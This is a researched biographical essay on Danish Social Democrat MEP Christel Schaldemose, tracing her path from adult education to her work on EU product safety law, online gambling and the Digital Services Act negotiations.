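# Christel Schaldemose: the career of a Danish Social Democrat in the European Parliament

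## From adult education in Denmark to a seat in the European Parliament, up to 2006

Christel Schaldemose, a Danish Social Democrat born in Odense on 4 August 1967, has been a Member of the European Parliament (MEP) since 15 October 2006 and one of its 14 Vice-Presidents since July 2024. The Parliament is directly elected and makes EU law together with the Council, where member states' governments vote. She is best known for leading the Parliament's negotiators on the Digital Services Act, the 2022 EU regulation on the duties of online services. She has never been a minister or sat in the Danish parliament, the Folketing, so her career is a fairly clear example of what a politician can achieve through committee work in Brussels.

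### Youth politics and evening classes

In 1983, the year she turned 16, Schaldemose became chair of the Social Democratic youth movement (DSU) in Søndersø, a district in the north of the island of Fyn. Her curriculum vitae, which the French digital-rights group La Quadrature du Net reproduces on *Political Memory*, its wiki about MEPs, begins with this post. From 1985 to 1989 she chaired DSU for the whole of Fyn and sat on its central council, finishing school in 1986. DSU recruits and trains young people for the Social Democratic party. It has its own branches, congresses and elected officers, so a teenager who chairs a region already has to organise members and get motions through meetings.

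The first political job on her CV was in adult education. In 1992 she became a regional consultant for the Workers' Educational Association (AOF in Danish), and from 1994 to 2001 she was a group consultant there.

Working in adult education is less of a step away from politics in Denmark than it may look to a foreign reader. Voluntary associations, subsidised by the municipalities, run much of the country's non-formal adult education, which includes evening classes, lectures and courses without exams. The Danes call this *folkeoplysning*, roughly "popular enlightenment", and trace it to the nineteenth-century pastor N.F.S. Grundtvig, who thought ordinary people needed schooling to take part in public life. Several of the large associations grew out of political movements. The trade unions and the Social Democrats founded the AOF in 1924, partly to give workers the education they had missed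 and partly to prepare them for office in unions, councils and the party. Liberals and conservatives have their own evening schools. The AOF's classes are open to anyone, but its ties to the unions and the party have made it a natural employer for young Social Democrats.

Mogens Jensen, who became Denmark's trade minister in 2014, took a similar route into politics. The biography in IVECF's *Minister of Trade and Development Cooperation of Denmark* lists two consultancies at the AOF and one at LO, the trade union confederation. The two careers show how close the evening schools, the unions and the party have been, though they are too few to establish a general pattern.

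In 2001 Schaldemose became head of the secretariat of the Danish Adult Education Association, the umbrella body that represents adult education associations to ministers, the Folketing and the municipalities. At the AOF she had worked for one movement's school, but her new members included the schools of rival movements, and she had to find positions they could all accept. That was probably useful preparation for the European Parliament, where no group has a majority.

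She took her degree in history at the University of Southern Denmark in 2002, after ten years of paid work in the field. It has stayed part of how she presents herself. In Arche Noah's *Min mangfoldighedsprofil*, a candidate questionnaire from an Austrian association that conserves old crop varieties, she gave her occupation as MEP and trained historian. (Asked which vegetable she would be, she chose a carrot, for the nourishment and the bite.)

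Schaldemose was also a Social Democratic candidate for the Folketing from 1999 to 2003 and again from 2005, but national politics never became her job. Candidacies can last for years because Danish parties choose their constituency candidates well before an election. Between her two candidacies, in June 2004, she stood for the European Parliament instead.

Schaldemose then received two public appointments related to citizen participation. In 2004 and 2005 she sat on a government think-tank on local democracy. Denmark was preparing to merge its 271 municipalities into 98, which meant fewer councillors and more distance between them and voters. From 2005 she also sat on the board of representatives of the Danish Board of Technology, a public body that advised the Folketing. It was known abroad for its consensus conferences on new technologies. In these, a panel of lay citizens prepared over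 a couple of weekends, questioned experts in public and then wrote recommendations for politicians. Schaldemose was not one of the staff who ran the panels, but the appointment is the first sign in her CV of an interest in technology as a political subject, about fifteen years before the Digital Services Act.

### The 2004 list and the vacant seat

She did not win a seat in June 2004, although the Social Democrats nearly doubled their 1999 vote. They took 618,412 votes, about a third of the total, and went from three of Denmark's 16 seats to five of 14. These figures come from the European Parliament's Copenhagen office (2009), which compiled a catalogue of all Danish members since 1973.

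Poul Nyrup Rasmussen, prime minister from 1993 to 2001, accounted for most of that result. He received 407,966 personal votes, then the highest number in any Danish European election, according to European Sources Online's *Europe is wonderful in Copenhagen*. Danes can vote for either a party or a single candidate, and a vote for a candidate also counts for the party. The party's total decides how many seats it gets. On a list like the Social Democrats', the seats then go to the candidates with the most personal votes, and those who miss out become substitutes. Nyrup Rasmussen's popularity therefore won seats for colleagues whom few people had voted for by name.

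| Social Democrat | Personal votes, June 2004 | In the Parliament |
|---|---|---|
| Poul Nyrup Rasmussen | 407,966 | from July 2004 |
| Henrik Dam Kristensen | 91,232 | July 2004 to 14 October 2006 |
| Britta Thomsen | 12,756 | from July 2004 |
| Ole Christensen | 10,534 | from July 2004 |
| Dan Jørgensen | 10,350 | from July 2004 |
| Christel Schaldemose | 9,350 | from 15 October 2006 |

Schaldemose finished exactly 1,000 votes behind Jørgensen, who took the fifth seat. She won only 1.5% of her party's vote, but three of the five colleagues elected directly also had little personal support.

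Her chance came from the party's troubles at home. In the general election of 8 February 2005 the Social Democrats won 25.9% of the vote, their poorest result in decades, and their leader, Mogens Lykketoft, announced that he would step down. *Centrum-rechtse coalitie wint Deense verkiezingen*, a news report on the result, named Kristensen among the possible new top figures. He had been a minister from 1994 to 2001, first for agriculture and food and then for social affairs, and was much better known than most of his colleagues in Brussels. The leadership went to Helle Thorning-Schmidt, who had been an MEP until 2004. In October 2006 Kristensen gave up his seat to become party secretary, running the party's organisation, and a year later he returned to the Folketing.

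European Sources Online described such moves as a trend, with young Danish politicians increasingly treating a spell in Brussels as experience to bring home. Kristensen also returned to Danish politics, though he was hardly a newcomer. Schaldemose stayed in the Parliament, but Politiken's *Hun bruger hammeren til at få styr på sine kolleger* (2026), an interview for her twentieth anniversary, opens with the remark that spending her whole career there had not been the plan at all.

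Entering as a substitute was not unusual. Five of the 14 Danish seats changed hands during the 2004-2009 term, and hers was the first. Johannes Lebech of the Social Liberals came in a year after her with 1,620 personal votes. Replacing a member involves few formalities because there is no by-election. When Søren Bo Søndergaard replaced Ole Krarup in January 2007, the Danish authorities notified the Parliament of the name and the date, and its President announced the change at the next sitting (European Parliament, 2007). A replacement has full rights immediately, while the Parliament checks their credentials.

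Some online biographies give 1 July 2006 as her first day, but that can't be right if Kristensen held the seat until 14 October, as the Parliament's catalogue records. Politiken also counts her twenty years from 15 October.

She joined the Socialist Group (now the Socialists and Democrats), an alliance of socialist, labour and social democratic parties that was then the second largest group in the Parliament. In its Danish leaflet, *Socialistgruppen i Europa-Parlamentet* (2005), the group promised more and better jobs, equality and solidarity. Groups share out committee places among their members, and the European Parliament ratified her appointment to the Committee on the Internal Market and Consumer Protection (IMCO) at her group's request. Kristensen had also sat on the committee, so Schaldemose more or less inherited the subject that became the focus of her career.

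Her other committee place looks more like a choice. She appears as a substitute on the culture and education committee in a list that the Danish parliament, Folketinget, drew up in February 2007. Committee substitutes, unlike substitutes on an electoral list, are MEPs who may attend and speak at all meetings but vote only when a full member from their group is away. The committee was then finishing the EU's new lifelong learning programme, whose adult education branch is named after Grundtvig.

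### How a law passes through the Parliament

IMCO handles the rules that let goods and services move freely between member states, covering technical requirements for products, customs, public procurement and most services other than finance. It also covers consumers' economic interests, while food safety and public health belong to the environment and health committees. EU laws on the safety of products such as toys and fireworks normally go through IMCO. The committee had existed in its current form for only two years when Schaldemose arrived.

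MEPs cannot formally propose laws. With few exceptions, only the Commission, the EU's executive, can. The European Parliament's *Minutes* (2006) for 23 October, eight days after Schaldemose took her seat, show what happens after a proposal is made, because the sitting dealt with proposals at nearly every stage of the procedure.

The Commission had just sent the Parliament a proposed directive on road infrastructure safety. The transport committee was responsible for it, and three other committees could give opinions. The responsible committee appoints a rapporteur, the MEP who drafts the Parliament's position, and other members table amendments to the draft. After the committee votes, the report goes to the full Parliament. A report on fireworks had reached that stage in October 2006, with Joel Hasse Ferreira as rapporteur for IMCO.

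If the Council accepts the Parliament's text, the law is ready for signature. Otherwise, the Council adopts its own position and the proposal returns to the Parliament for a second reading, as the large chemicals regulation REACH had done by October 2006. To change or reject the Council's text at this stage, the Parliament needs a majority of all its members, including those who are absent. Any remaining dispute goes to a conciliation committee with equal numbers from the Parliament and the Council. If the committee cannot agree, the proposal fails. This procedure was called codecision in 2006 and has been the ordinary legislative procedure since the Lisbon Treaty of 2009.

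In practice, Parliament and the Council settle most of their differences in trilogues, closed meetings between their negotiators and the Commission's. Increasingly, they agree before the first reading is over, which makes the later stages unnecessary. The individual negotiators therefore matter more than the formal procedure suggests.

The rapporteur is the most important of them on the Parliament's side. A rapporteur's report contains the proposed amendments and a draft resolution for the whole chamber to vote on. Jørgensen (2006) wrote such a report, *Report on the proposal for a directive of the European Parliament*, for a law on clean road vehicles two years after he narrowly beat Schaldemose to the fifth seat. The rapporteur writes the first draft, which everyone else has to react to, suggests compromises and leads the Parliament's team in the trilogues. But the rapporteur has only one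 vote, and a committee majority can rewrite the draft against the rapporteur's wishes. The trilogue team works within a mandate from the Parliament, and a deal with the Council is not final until the Parliament has voted for it. The Commission also has some leverage, because the Council must be unanimous to adopt an amendment that the Commission has rejected.

Each of the other groups may name a shadow rapporteur, who follows the file, tables the group's amendments and takes part in the negotiations. Shadows have no veto, and their influence depends on whether the rapporteur needs their group's votes. A shadow from a large group can shape a law almost as much as its rapporteur, while one from a small group may find the compromise already made. Members at every level of seniority do this work. The European Parliament's *Christel SCHALDEMOSE* page lists her as shadow rapporteur on two product-law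 reports in February 2026, when she was already a Vice-President.

On the same October day, IMCO also tabled an own-initiative report by Barbara Weiler on public-private partnerships. In such a report, Parliament gives its view or asks the Commission to act, but the report is not binding. Writing one is often the easiest way for a new MEP to take on a subject.

Each political group has a coordinator in each committee, and the coordinators settle who gets which report. The groups receive points according to their size, and the coordinators bid with them. A major law takes more points than a minor one, and a group that uses many points on one report has fewer left for the next. The winning group's coordinator then has a large say in which colleague takes the report. Coordinators also recommend how their group's members should vote in committee. Schaldemose later held this post in IMCO for the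 Socialists and Democrats, according to *Christel Schaldemose*, a speaker's biography from the Brussels think-tank Bruegel. A coordinator cannot take a report if another group bids more for it, and cannot order members to follow the group's line, because EU law gives every MEP a free vote.

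## Product safety and consumer law, 2006 to 2019

On 20 March 2007 Schaldemose received her first report, on how the EU should write future product safety laws. Product safety became her specialism and the subject of most of her larger files until 2018. The main exception was online gambling.

### A common framework for product laws

Since 1985 the EU has regulated many products through the New Approach, in which the law sets only the safety results a product must achieve and European standards supply the technical detail. By 2007 there were separate directives for toys, lifts, electrical equipment and many other goods. They sometimes defined the same terms differently, and national authorities enforced them unevenly. According to *Common framework for the marketing of products*, an entry in Parltrack's database of Parliament files, the Commission also saw differences between testing bodies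 and some distrust of conformity markings.

In February 2007 the Commission proposed three laws. Schaldemose became rapporteur for the common framework, a set of model provisions for use in later product laws. André Brie, of the German Left, was rapporteur for a regulation on market surveillance, the checks that national authorities make on goods already on sale. Alexander Stubb, a Finnish conservative, was rapporteur for a regulation on goods not covered by common EU rules.

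The work became more urgent that summer, when Mattel recalled millions of toys made in China, some with lead paint and others with loose magnets. In the debate on the three reports, printed in the European Parliament's *Verbatim report of proceedings* (2008), IMCO chair Arlene McCarthy complained that European authorities had acted only in September on a product recalled in the United States in July.

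Schaldemose's main change concerned importers. The Commission wanted them to "verify" that the manufacturer had assessed the product, but her committee changed "verify" to "ensure", which makes the importer answerable for the result. Importers would also have to test samples and keep a register of complaints where the risk justified it. She told the Parliament that the duty to sell only safe products applied equally to a manufacturer in China, an importer in Cologne and a distributor in Copenhagen.

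The committee had also wanted to make importers jointly liable with foreign manufacturers for damage from dangerous products. The final text, *Decision No 768/2008/EC on a common framework for the marketing of products* (2008), only refers to the existing product liability directive, which already made importers liable.

### How a toy gets its CE marking

The European Union's *Directive 2009/48/EC on the safety of toys* (2009) was the first law to use the framework. Suppose a company in China makes a plastic duck for two-year-olds, and a Danish importer wants to sell it.

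The manufacturer starts with the essential requirements. The duck and the chemicals in it must not endanger a child who uses it as intended or in a way that is foreseeable given how children behave. Two-year-olds put things in their mouths, so the duck must not shed parts small enough to choke on.

Standards turn safety requirements into criteria that a laboratory can test. European standards bodies write them at the Commission's request. The main toy standard, EN 71, uses a small cylinder to test loose parts, and a part that fits inside it fails. Once the Official Journal has published the reference to a standard, a toy that meets the standard has a "presumption of conformity", which means that authorities must assume it satisfies the requirements the standard covers unless they can show otherwise. Standards are voluntary, but a manufacturer that chooses another solution needs outside confirmation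 that it works. A government that finds a standard too weak can object to it.

The manufacturer must then show that the duck meets the requirements, a step called conformity assessment. It analyses hazards such as chemicals, sharp edges, flammability and hygiene. If it has applied standards that cover all the relevant hazards, it can check its own production. Otherwise, or if it thinks the toy's design or purpose calls for an outside check, it must submit the duck to a notified body, an independent testing organisation approved by a member state.

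The manufacturer then signs a declaration of conformity, by which it takes responsibility for the duck, and adds the CE marking. It keeps the technical file for ten years. The importer checks that this has been done and puts its name and address on the toy or packaging. The shop checks the marking and documents. Member states may not keep out a duck that complies. Inspectors presume that a CE-marked toy is in order, but they can ask for the file, which is normally due within 30 days, and take the toy off the market if it is unsafe.

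A toy can therefore reach the shops without any authority or outside laboratory having seen it. Many consumers don't realise this. McCarthy brought an electric kettle with a CE marking into the chamber and said people would wrongly take the marking as proof that the kettle was safe. Günter Verheugen, the industry commissioner, agreed that the marking had never been meant as consumer information. The German Christian Democrat Peter Liese repeated a joke that CE stood for "Chinese export".

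Schaldemose chose to keep the marking but require member states to take legal action against companies that misused it. Brie's regulation allowed criminal penalties in serious cases. The Commission also had to study whether consumers needed a separate safety mark, but the EU never introduced one.

### A political promise that mostly held

The sharpest criticism of the framework came from Schaldemose's own political group. Karin Scheele, an Austrian Social Democrat, reported that the Environment Committee had rejected the proposal because it was not binding. Many committee members also distrusted a system that let manufacturers vouch for their own goods and left authorities to prove them wrong. Scheele supported a compromise that would let lawmakers decide case by case whether to use the New Approach.

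Her first objection was correct. A regulation would have bound companies directly, whereas the decision affects them only when a product law copies its provisions. The Parliament and the Council made a political commitment to copy them, but they can depart from the model if they give reasons.

The Parliament approved the framework on 21 February 2008. The conservative, socialist, liberal and green groups had jointly tabled the text agreed with the Council, according to Agence Europe's *EP gives go-ahead to “free movement of goods” package* (2008). The Council accepted the framework in June.

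Lawmakers have largely kept their promise. In 2011 the Commission proposed aligning ten more directives with Decision 768/2008/EC, covering products such as lifts, fireworks and measuring instruments. The Parliament and the Council adopted all ten new versions in 2013 and 2014. Under recital 9 of the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), the rules for high-risk AI systems should also be consistent with the decision.

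It is harder to say whether products became much safer. The preamble to *Regulation (EU) 2025/2509 on the safety of toys* (2025), which replaces the 2009 directive, cites an evaluation that found the old rules generally effective but many unsafe toys still on the market. The new law follows Schaldemose's framework as far as possible, so lawmakers evidently did not blame the framework for the unsafe toys.

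### Copyright and online gambling

In April 2008 Schaldemose publicly changed her mind about copyright on the internet. "I am willing to admit it. I was wrong," she wrote. La Quadrature du Net's wiki, which quotes the passage, says she had held conventional pro-copyright views until she read widely and talked to lobbyists and to IT-Politisk Forening, a Danish digital-rights association.

La Quadrature campaigned for the position she moved towards, so this is a friendly account. But its own scores for her votes, out of 100, don't show a clear shift. She scored 82.9 a year before the article, 100 twelve days before it and 49.4 on a telecoms package that September. Her later scores were higher, and in 2010 she signed a declaration criticising the secrecy of talks on the anti-counterfeiting treaty ACTA.

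Her next large own-initiative report was about who should regulate online gambling. In the European Parliament's *Report on the integrity of online gambling* (2009), she put the market at €2 to 3 billion in 2004, about 5% of all gambling in the EU, and expected it to grow rapidly. Twenty member states allowed online gambling and seven banned it. Thirteen of those that allowed it had open markets, and the rest had monopolies, nearly all state-owned.

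The Commission was pursuing ten countries, including Denmark, over their limits on foreign gambling operators. The Court of Justice had ruled that the freedom to provide services covers gambling. But it let governments restrict gambling to protect consumers or public order, if they did so consistently, without discrimination and no more than necessary.

Schaldemose sided with the national governments and wanted operators to obey the law of the country where the customer lives. For most online services, EU law relies mainly on the rules of the country where the company is based. Her reasons were largely practical. An online operator can't see whether a customer is drunk or under age, or whether the credit card belongs to them. Dishonest operators can set up a site and disappear quickly. People also gamble alone online, with nobody there to suggest stopping.

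The report also defended the use of gambling profits to pay for sport and other good causes, as several countries did. In Denmark, the state-controlled company Danske Spil supported sport, culture and voluntary associations in this way.

The report suggested examining a monthly spending limit, or prepaid cards that gamblers would have to buy in a shop. It also supported better age checks and a ban on credit and bonus offers. Schaldemose would accept an industry code of conduct only as an addition to legislation.

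IMCO adopted the report by 32 votes to 10 (European Parliament, *Integrity of online gambling*, 2009). Malcolm Harbour, a British Conservative, led the minority, who thought gambling was a business like any other and should come under internal market rules (Agence Europe, 2009). He tabled an alternative resolution proposing a strict European code of conduct (Agence Europe, 2009).

On 10 March the full Parliament backed Schaldemose by 544 votes to 36, with 66 abstentions. An article on the legal database vLex called the result misleading because of national differences and a minority opinion from 11 MEPs, who thought the report twisted reality. "Misleading" seems too strong, since 11 dissenters don't make the vote close, but the topic was clearly more divisive than the figures suggest.

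Two years later the Parliament adopted a report by the German liberal Jürgen Creutzmann that was friendlier to the industry and asked for common licensing standards. Gambling companies welcomed it, "in stark contrast" to Schaldemose's, according to CMS Law-Now's *European Parliament approves Creutzmann report on online gambling* (2011). But Creutzmann accepted that member states should go on regulating gambling themselves. The Commission followed in 2014 with a non-binding recommendation on protecting players. Regulation stayed with the member states, as Schaldemose's side had wanted on this central question.

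In June 2009 Danish voters elected her directly for the first time, although the Social Democrats fell to 21.5% of the vote and from five seats to four.

### The dispute over "made in" labels

In her second term, Schaldemose returned to a gap in the product rules. The 2008 framework covered goods with their own EU law, such as toys. Furniture and many other consumer goods came under the General Product Safety Directive of 2001, which imposed a broad duty to sell only safe products. National inspectors therefore worked with two overlapping sets of rules.

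In an own-initiative report that the Parliament adopted in March 2011, she asked the Commission for a single system of market surveillance covering both groups of products. She also asked for more resources for inspectors and a public database of dangerous products. The request for resources was probably the most important, because merging two laws would not put more inspectors in ports and warehouses. It was probably also the hardest to secure, because member states pay for the inspectors.

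The Commission responded in February 2013 with two proposals, one on consumer product safety and one on market surveillance. Schaldemose became rapporteur for the product safety proposal. She presented IMCO's 92 amendments to the full Parliament in April 2014, according to the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation on consumer product safety* (2014). Parliament supported her by a comfortable majority.

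Most of the proposal caused little controversy, but one article would have required manufacturers and importers to mark nearly all non-food consumer goods with their country of origin. Companies producing in the EU could have either named the member state or written "Made in EU".

Supporters, including Schaldemose, argued that the label would help authorities trace dangerous goods and consumers make informed choices. The United States and other trading partners already required origin marks on imports. Italian and other southern European makers of shoes, ceramics and textiles also hoped that customers would pay more for goods they knew were European.

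Opponents replied that a product's origin does not show whether it is safe. They also thought the label could mislead, because a product may have parts from ten countries. Customs rules assign it to the country where it was last substantially processed, so a machine designed in Germany with mostly German parts might have to carry another country's name. German industry feared that "Made in Germany" would lose value. Others saw extra costs for small firms and disguised protectionism.

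Opponents of requiring origin labels had the better argument on safety. An inspector can't find a factory from the words "Made in China", but can from a name and address, which the proposal required anyway. The labels were easier to justify as information for consumers, but that had less to do with product safety, and including them put the whole safety law at risk.

That risk became real in the Council. Italy, France and Spain were among the label's supporters, while Germany, the United Kingdom and most northern governments opposed it. The supporters could not reach a qualified majority, and they would not let the rest of the law pass without the label. Attempts to limit the label to a few sectors, such as footwear and ceramics, also failed.

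The Commission eventually withdrew the proposal and presented a new one in 2021. It became Regulation (EU) 2023/988 on general product safety, with the Czech liberal Dita Charanzová as rapporteur. The regulation covers online sales and consumers' right to a remedy, but it does not include a general duty to show the country of origin. The update had taken ten years, largely because of the article on origin labelling. The Parliament bears some responsibility because it had made the label part of its position, but the Council never agreed on a negotiating position.

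At the election of May 2014 Schaldemose kept her seat, while the Social Democrats fell to 19.1% and three seats.

### Food packaging and car emissions

Her report on food contact materials dealt with chemicals that pass from packaging, kitchenware and factory equipment into food. A 2004 regulation requires these materials to be safe and lists 17 groups for which the EU can set detailed rules. By 2016 the EU had set them for only four: plastics, ceramics, regenerated cellulose, and "active and intelligent" materials such as packaging that absorbs oxygen.

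For paper, cardboard, inks, glues, coatings and metals, companies had to follow the general safety duty and any national rules, so the same pizza box could be legal in one member state and illegal in another. The toy rules combine a broad requirement with standards for how manufacturers can meet it. Most food packaging had no such standards at EU level.

Schaldemose asked the Commission to write common rules, starting with the materials that posed the greatest risk, and to take account of the combined effect of different chemicals. The Parliament adopted her report by a large majority in October 2016. The report was not binding, but the Commission did carry out an evaluation, published in 2022, which confirmed many of the same gaps.

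She was also a member of the Parliament's committee of inquiry into car emissions in 2016 and 2017, but did not chair it or write its report. The Parliament set up the committee after US authorities revealed in September 2015 that Volkswagen had fitted diesel cars with software that detected official tests and cut emissions during them. The committee questioned ministers, officials and car makers, but could not force witnesses to appear.

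The committee found that the Commission and national governments had known for years that diesel cars emitted far more nitrogen oxides on the road than in the laboratory. EU law banned devices that switch off emission controls, but national authorities had not looked for them. The committee called this maladministration, and the Parliament adopted its recommendations in April 2017. A 2018 law allowed the Commission to test cars itself and fine manufacturers up to €30,000 per vehicle.

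The affair also bears on the old argument about CE marking. Cars, unlike most toys, need approval from a public authority before they go on sale, but that did not stop the cheating. Outside approval is of limited use if the manufacturer knows exactly how the test works and nobody checks the product afterwards.

### A first law on online platforms

Schaldemose turned from product safety to online platforms in 2018, when she became rapporteur for a regulation on the fair treatment of businesses that sell through them. Many hotels depend on booking sites, and many small retailers on marketplaces such as Amazon. A platform could close their account or push them down the search results without explaining why. A small company might then lose most of its customers overnight, with little prospect of a quick remedy in court.

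The Commission proposed the regulation in April 2018, and the Parliament and the Council agreed on a text in February 2019. Platforms must write their terms in plain language and normally give businesses at least 15 days' notice of changes. They must give reasons when they suspend a business, and usually 30 days' notice before they close its account. Platforms and search engines must also disclose the main factors that determine rankings. All but the smallest platforms need an internal complaints system, and trade associations can sue on behalf of affected businesses.

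These duties mostly require platforms to explain what they do. A marketplace may still favour its own products over those of its sellers, as long as it discloses the different treatment. The Parliament approved the regulation in April 2019, at its last session before the election, and platforms had until July 2020 to comply. But the regulation gave Schaldemose experience with ranking, complaints and account suspensions before she took on the Digital Services Act, which deals with similar problems for ordinary users.

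## Re-election in 2019 and the Digital Services Act, 2019 to 2024

On 26 May 2019 Danish voters re-elected Schaldemose to the Parliament, where she had sat for more than twelve years. The Social Democrats rose from 19.1% to 21.5% of the vote and kept their three seats. Jeppe Kofod, their lead candidate, gave up his seat to become foreign minister before the new Parliament met, and Schaldemose became head of the party's delegation.

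Schaldemose was already a member of the Parliament when the new term opened on 2 July 2019, and her service continued without a break. Some directories, including EUmatrix, give that date as the start of her mandate.

She was also her group's coordinator in IMCO and, from September 2020 to March 2022, a member of the Parliament's special committee on artificial intelligence. In February 2021 she became chair of the delegation for relations with Japan, after about twelve years as a member, though Bruegel's biography calls her its interim head. These delegations keep in touch with other countries' parliaments but do not negotiate for the EU.

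The coordinator's post probably helped Schaldemose most in becoming rapporteur for the Digital Services Act (DSA). The Commission proposed the DSA and the Digital Markets Act on 15 December 2020 (European Commission, 2022). The DSA sets out what online services owe their users and the public, while the Digital Markets Act limits the power of the largest companies over their competitors. Parliament's two largest groups took one law each, and Andreas Schwab, a German Christian Democrat, became rapporteur for the Digital Markets Act. The DSA was far broader than the platform-to-business regulation Schaldemose had finished in 2019.

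### How the law works

The DSA keeps a liability rule from the EU's e-commerce directive of 2000. A company that stores content for its users is not liable for illegal content it does not know about. Once it knows, it keeps this protection only if it acts "expeditiously" to remove the content or block access to it. Article 6, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2020)825* (2022), sets no deadline in hours or days. Under Article 8, nobody may oblige a company to monitor everything its users post.

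A platform that loses the protection is liable only if a court finds that it broke another EU or national law. Those other laws also define which content is illegal; the DSA itself does not ban hate speech or dangerous toys.

The "notice and action" rules cover how a platform learns of illegal content. Suppose a trader outside the EU offers a toy with loose magnets on an online marketplace. The marketplace must give a parent an easy electronic way to report the toy, then assess the report and tell the parent its decision. If the report is precise enough for a careful company to see that the toy is illegal, the marketplace is treated as knowing about it and risks losing its protection from liability if it leaves the offer online.

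If the marketplace removes the offer, it must tell the trader why. Either side can complain to the marketplace, then go to court or to an independent dispute body, whose decisions are not binding. Platforms must give priority to reports from "trusted flaggers", organisations that a national authority has recognised for their expertise.

The heaviest duties fall on platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. The European Parliament's *Digital Services Act* (2022), a summary of the final act, lists the risks they must assess every year, including the spread of illegal content, harm to fundamental rights, election manipulation, violence against women and harm to children. The companies must then reduce these risks, for instance by changing their design or ranking algorithms, and pay independent auditors to check their work.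 Only the Commission supervises these duties, and it can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover.

Under the Digital Services Act, as with CE-marked toys, companies check themselves first and the authorities check afterwards. But nobody has a test for whether an algorithm harms public debate that is equivalent to the small-parts cylinder, which identifies toy parts a child could choke on. Much therefore depends on how strictly the Commission reviews the companies' assessments.

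### From draft to law

Schaldemose's *Draft report on the proposal for a regulation* (2021) came out on 28 May with 182 amendments. She listed 56 organisations, authorities and individuals who had given her input, including Amazon, Facebook, TikTok, the consumer organisation BEUC and the digital-rights network EDRi. She accepted the Commission's structure but thought its one-size-fits-all approach would not stop the sale of illegal goods on marketplaces. She wrote that the collection of personal data for advertising had "spiralled out of control", and she did not believe transparency alone would fix it.

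When IMCO debated the draft on 21 June, members welcomed her work but were still far from a compromise, according to Agence Europe's *DSA/DMA, MEPs discuss definition of ‘gatekeepers’ and fight against targeted advertising*. On 14 December, the committee adopted a revised report by 36 votes to 7, with 2 abstentions (Agence Europe, *European Parliament Committee adopts Christel Schaldemose’s draft report on DSA proposal*).

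The full Parliament made further changes on 20 January 2022 and adopted the text by 530 votes to 78, with 80 abstentions (Rogal, 2022, *European Parliament adopts position on Digital Services Act*). The adopted text became the mandate for Schaldemose's team in the trilogues. The European Parliament's *Digital Services Act* (2022), a summary of the January text, shows that MEPs had by then softened several of her rules and added others.

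France, which held the Council presidency, led the talks for the governments. The last trilogue began on the morning of Friday 22 April, two days before the French presidential run-off, and ended in a deal that night after more than 16 hours, according to Agence Europe's *DSA, provisional agreement between EU Council and European Parliament*. Russia's invasion of Ukraine had led the negotiators to add an emergency power. In a crisis, the Commission can require the largest platforms to limit urgent threats on their services for up to three months.

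On 5 July 2022 Parliament gave the Digital Services Act its final approval by 539 votes to 54, with 30 abstentions (European Parliament, *Digital Services Act*, 2022). The law entered into force on 16 November 2022 and has applied in full since 17 February 2024. The largest platforms had to comply earlier, four months after the Commission designated them. In September 2022 *The Parliament Magazine*, which covers EU politics, gave Schaldemose its annual MEP Award for consumer rights.

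### What she won and what she lost

Schaldemose had the most success with the rights of individual users, and less with the rules that would have cost platforms most. She wanted people to be able to complain when a platform rejected their reports, as well as when it removed their posts. She also asked for a 90-day limit on dispute proceedings and a way to contact platforms that does not rely only on automated tools. The final law contains all of this, although complex disputes may take up to 180 days.

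| | Her draft, May 2021 | Parliament's position, January 2022 | Final law, October 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted advertising | Off unless the user agrees | Refusing as easy as agreeing; no targeting of minors, or of vulnerable groups through sensitive data | No ads based on profiling for minors, or on profiling with sensitive data for anyone |
| Dark patterns (manipulative design) | No manipulation through recommender systems | No deceptive or nudging techniques | General ban, with exceptions for practices under two other EU laws |
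| Recommender systems | Profiling off by default on all platforms | A choice without profiling on the largest platforms | The same choice, plus disclosure of the main ranking criteria on most platforms |
| Marketplaces | Loss of protection for some unsafe goods from outside the EU | Best efforts to check traders; public register of removed products | Checks on traders, random product checks and warnings to buyers |
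| Removal of illegal content | Within 24 hours or seven days of knowing | Without undue delay | "Expeditiously" |

Schaldemose did not get the advertising rule she had asked for, but the Parliament won two bans that her draft did not contain. The bans are stricter than her rule in one respect, because users cannot waive them by clicking "accept". However, the ban on targeting minors applies only when a platform knows with reasonable certainty that the user is a minor. For most adults, data protection law still governs targeted advertising. Her proposed default would probably have affected the companies' income much more than the bans, since many people never change a setting.

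The Commission had proposed transparency duties for recommender systems, which decide what appears in a user's feed, but only for the largest platforms. Schaldemose succeeded in extending these duties to most other platforms. However, only the largest platforms have to offer a feed without profiling, and users must choose it themselves. Her draft would also have let users see and delete the profiles that shape their feeds.

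She also proposed that platforms put "trustworthy sources", such as public authorities and scientists, at the top of search results on matters of public interest. This proposal was also dropped, which is probably for the best, because platforms would have had to decide which sources were trustworthy, and authorities are sometimes wrong.

The ban on dark patterns was a clear gain for the Parliament, because the Commission had not proposed one. It is also wider than Schaldemose's draft, which dealt only with recommender systems. But Article 25 excludes practices that come under the EU's directive on unfair commercial practices or its data protection regulation. Those two laws cover much of what companies do to get consumers' money and data. A misleading cookie banner, for example, is normally a matter for the data protection authorities.

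When it announced the April deal in *Digital Services Act*, the European Parliament promised that cancelling a subscription would become as easy as taking one out. The final article does not require this and only allows the Commission to issue guidelines on services that are harder to cancel than to take out.

The rules on online marketplaces were closest to her earlier work, but she failed to get her most important proposal on them adopted. In 2008 she had made importers answerable for the safety of toys and other goods from outside the EU. When a consumer orders directly from a seller in China, there may be no importer. Under her draft, a marketplace would have lost its protection from liability if a product broke safety rules and there was no responsible company in the EU, or that company did not answer claims. Consumers could then have sought redress from the marketplace, which could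 have sought it from the trader.

The final law kept a narrower exception from the Commission's proposal. A marketplace loses its protection from liability under consumer law if an average consumer would believe that it was the seller or controlled the seller. Marketplaces must also collect traders' details, make random checks against official databases and warn buyers when they learn that a product was illegal. Users can seek compensation if a platform breaks its duties under the DSA. But a parent whose child is hurt by a toy cannot claim compensation from the marketplace merely because the toy was dangerous.

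Schaldemose had written that the principle "what is illegal offline should also be illegal online" had to be "more than just words". She only partly achieved this for online marketplaces. A shop in Odense that imports a dangerous toy is liable for it, but an online marketplace that arranges the same sale often is not.

She also feared, wrongly, that a threshold of 45 million users would leave out every marketplace, so she wanted to include any platform with a turnover above €50 million in the EU. The final law has only the user threshold, but the Commission's first list of very large platforms, in April 2023, included Amazon, AliExpress and Zalando.

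### Algorithms and artificial intelligence

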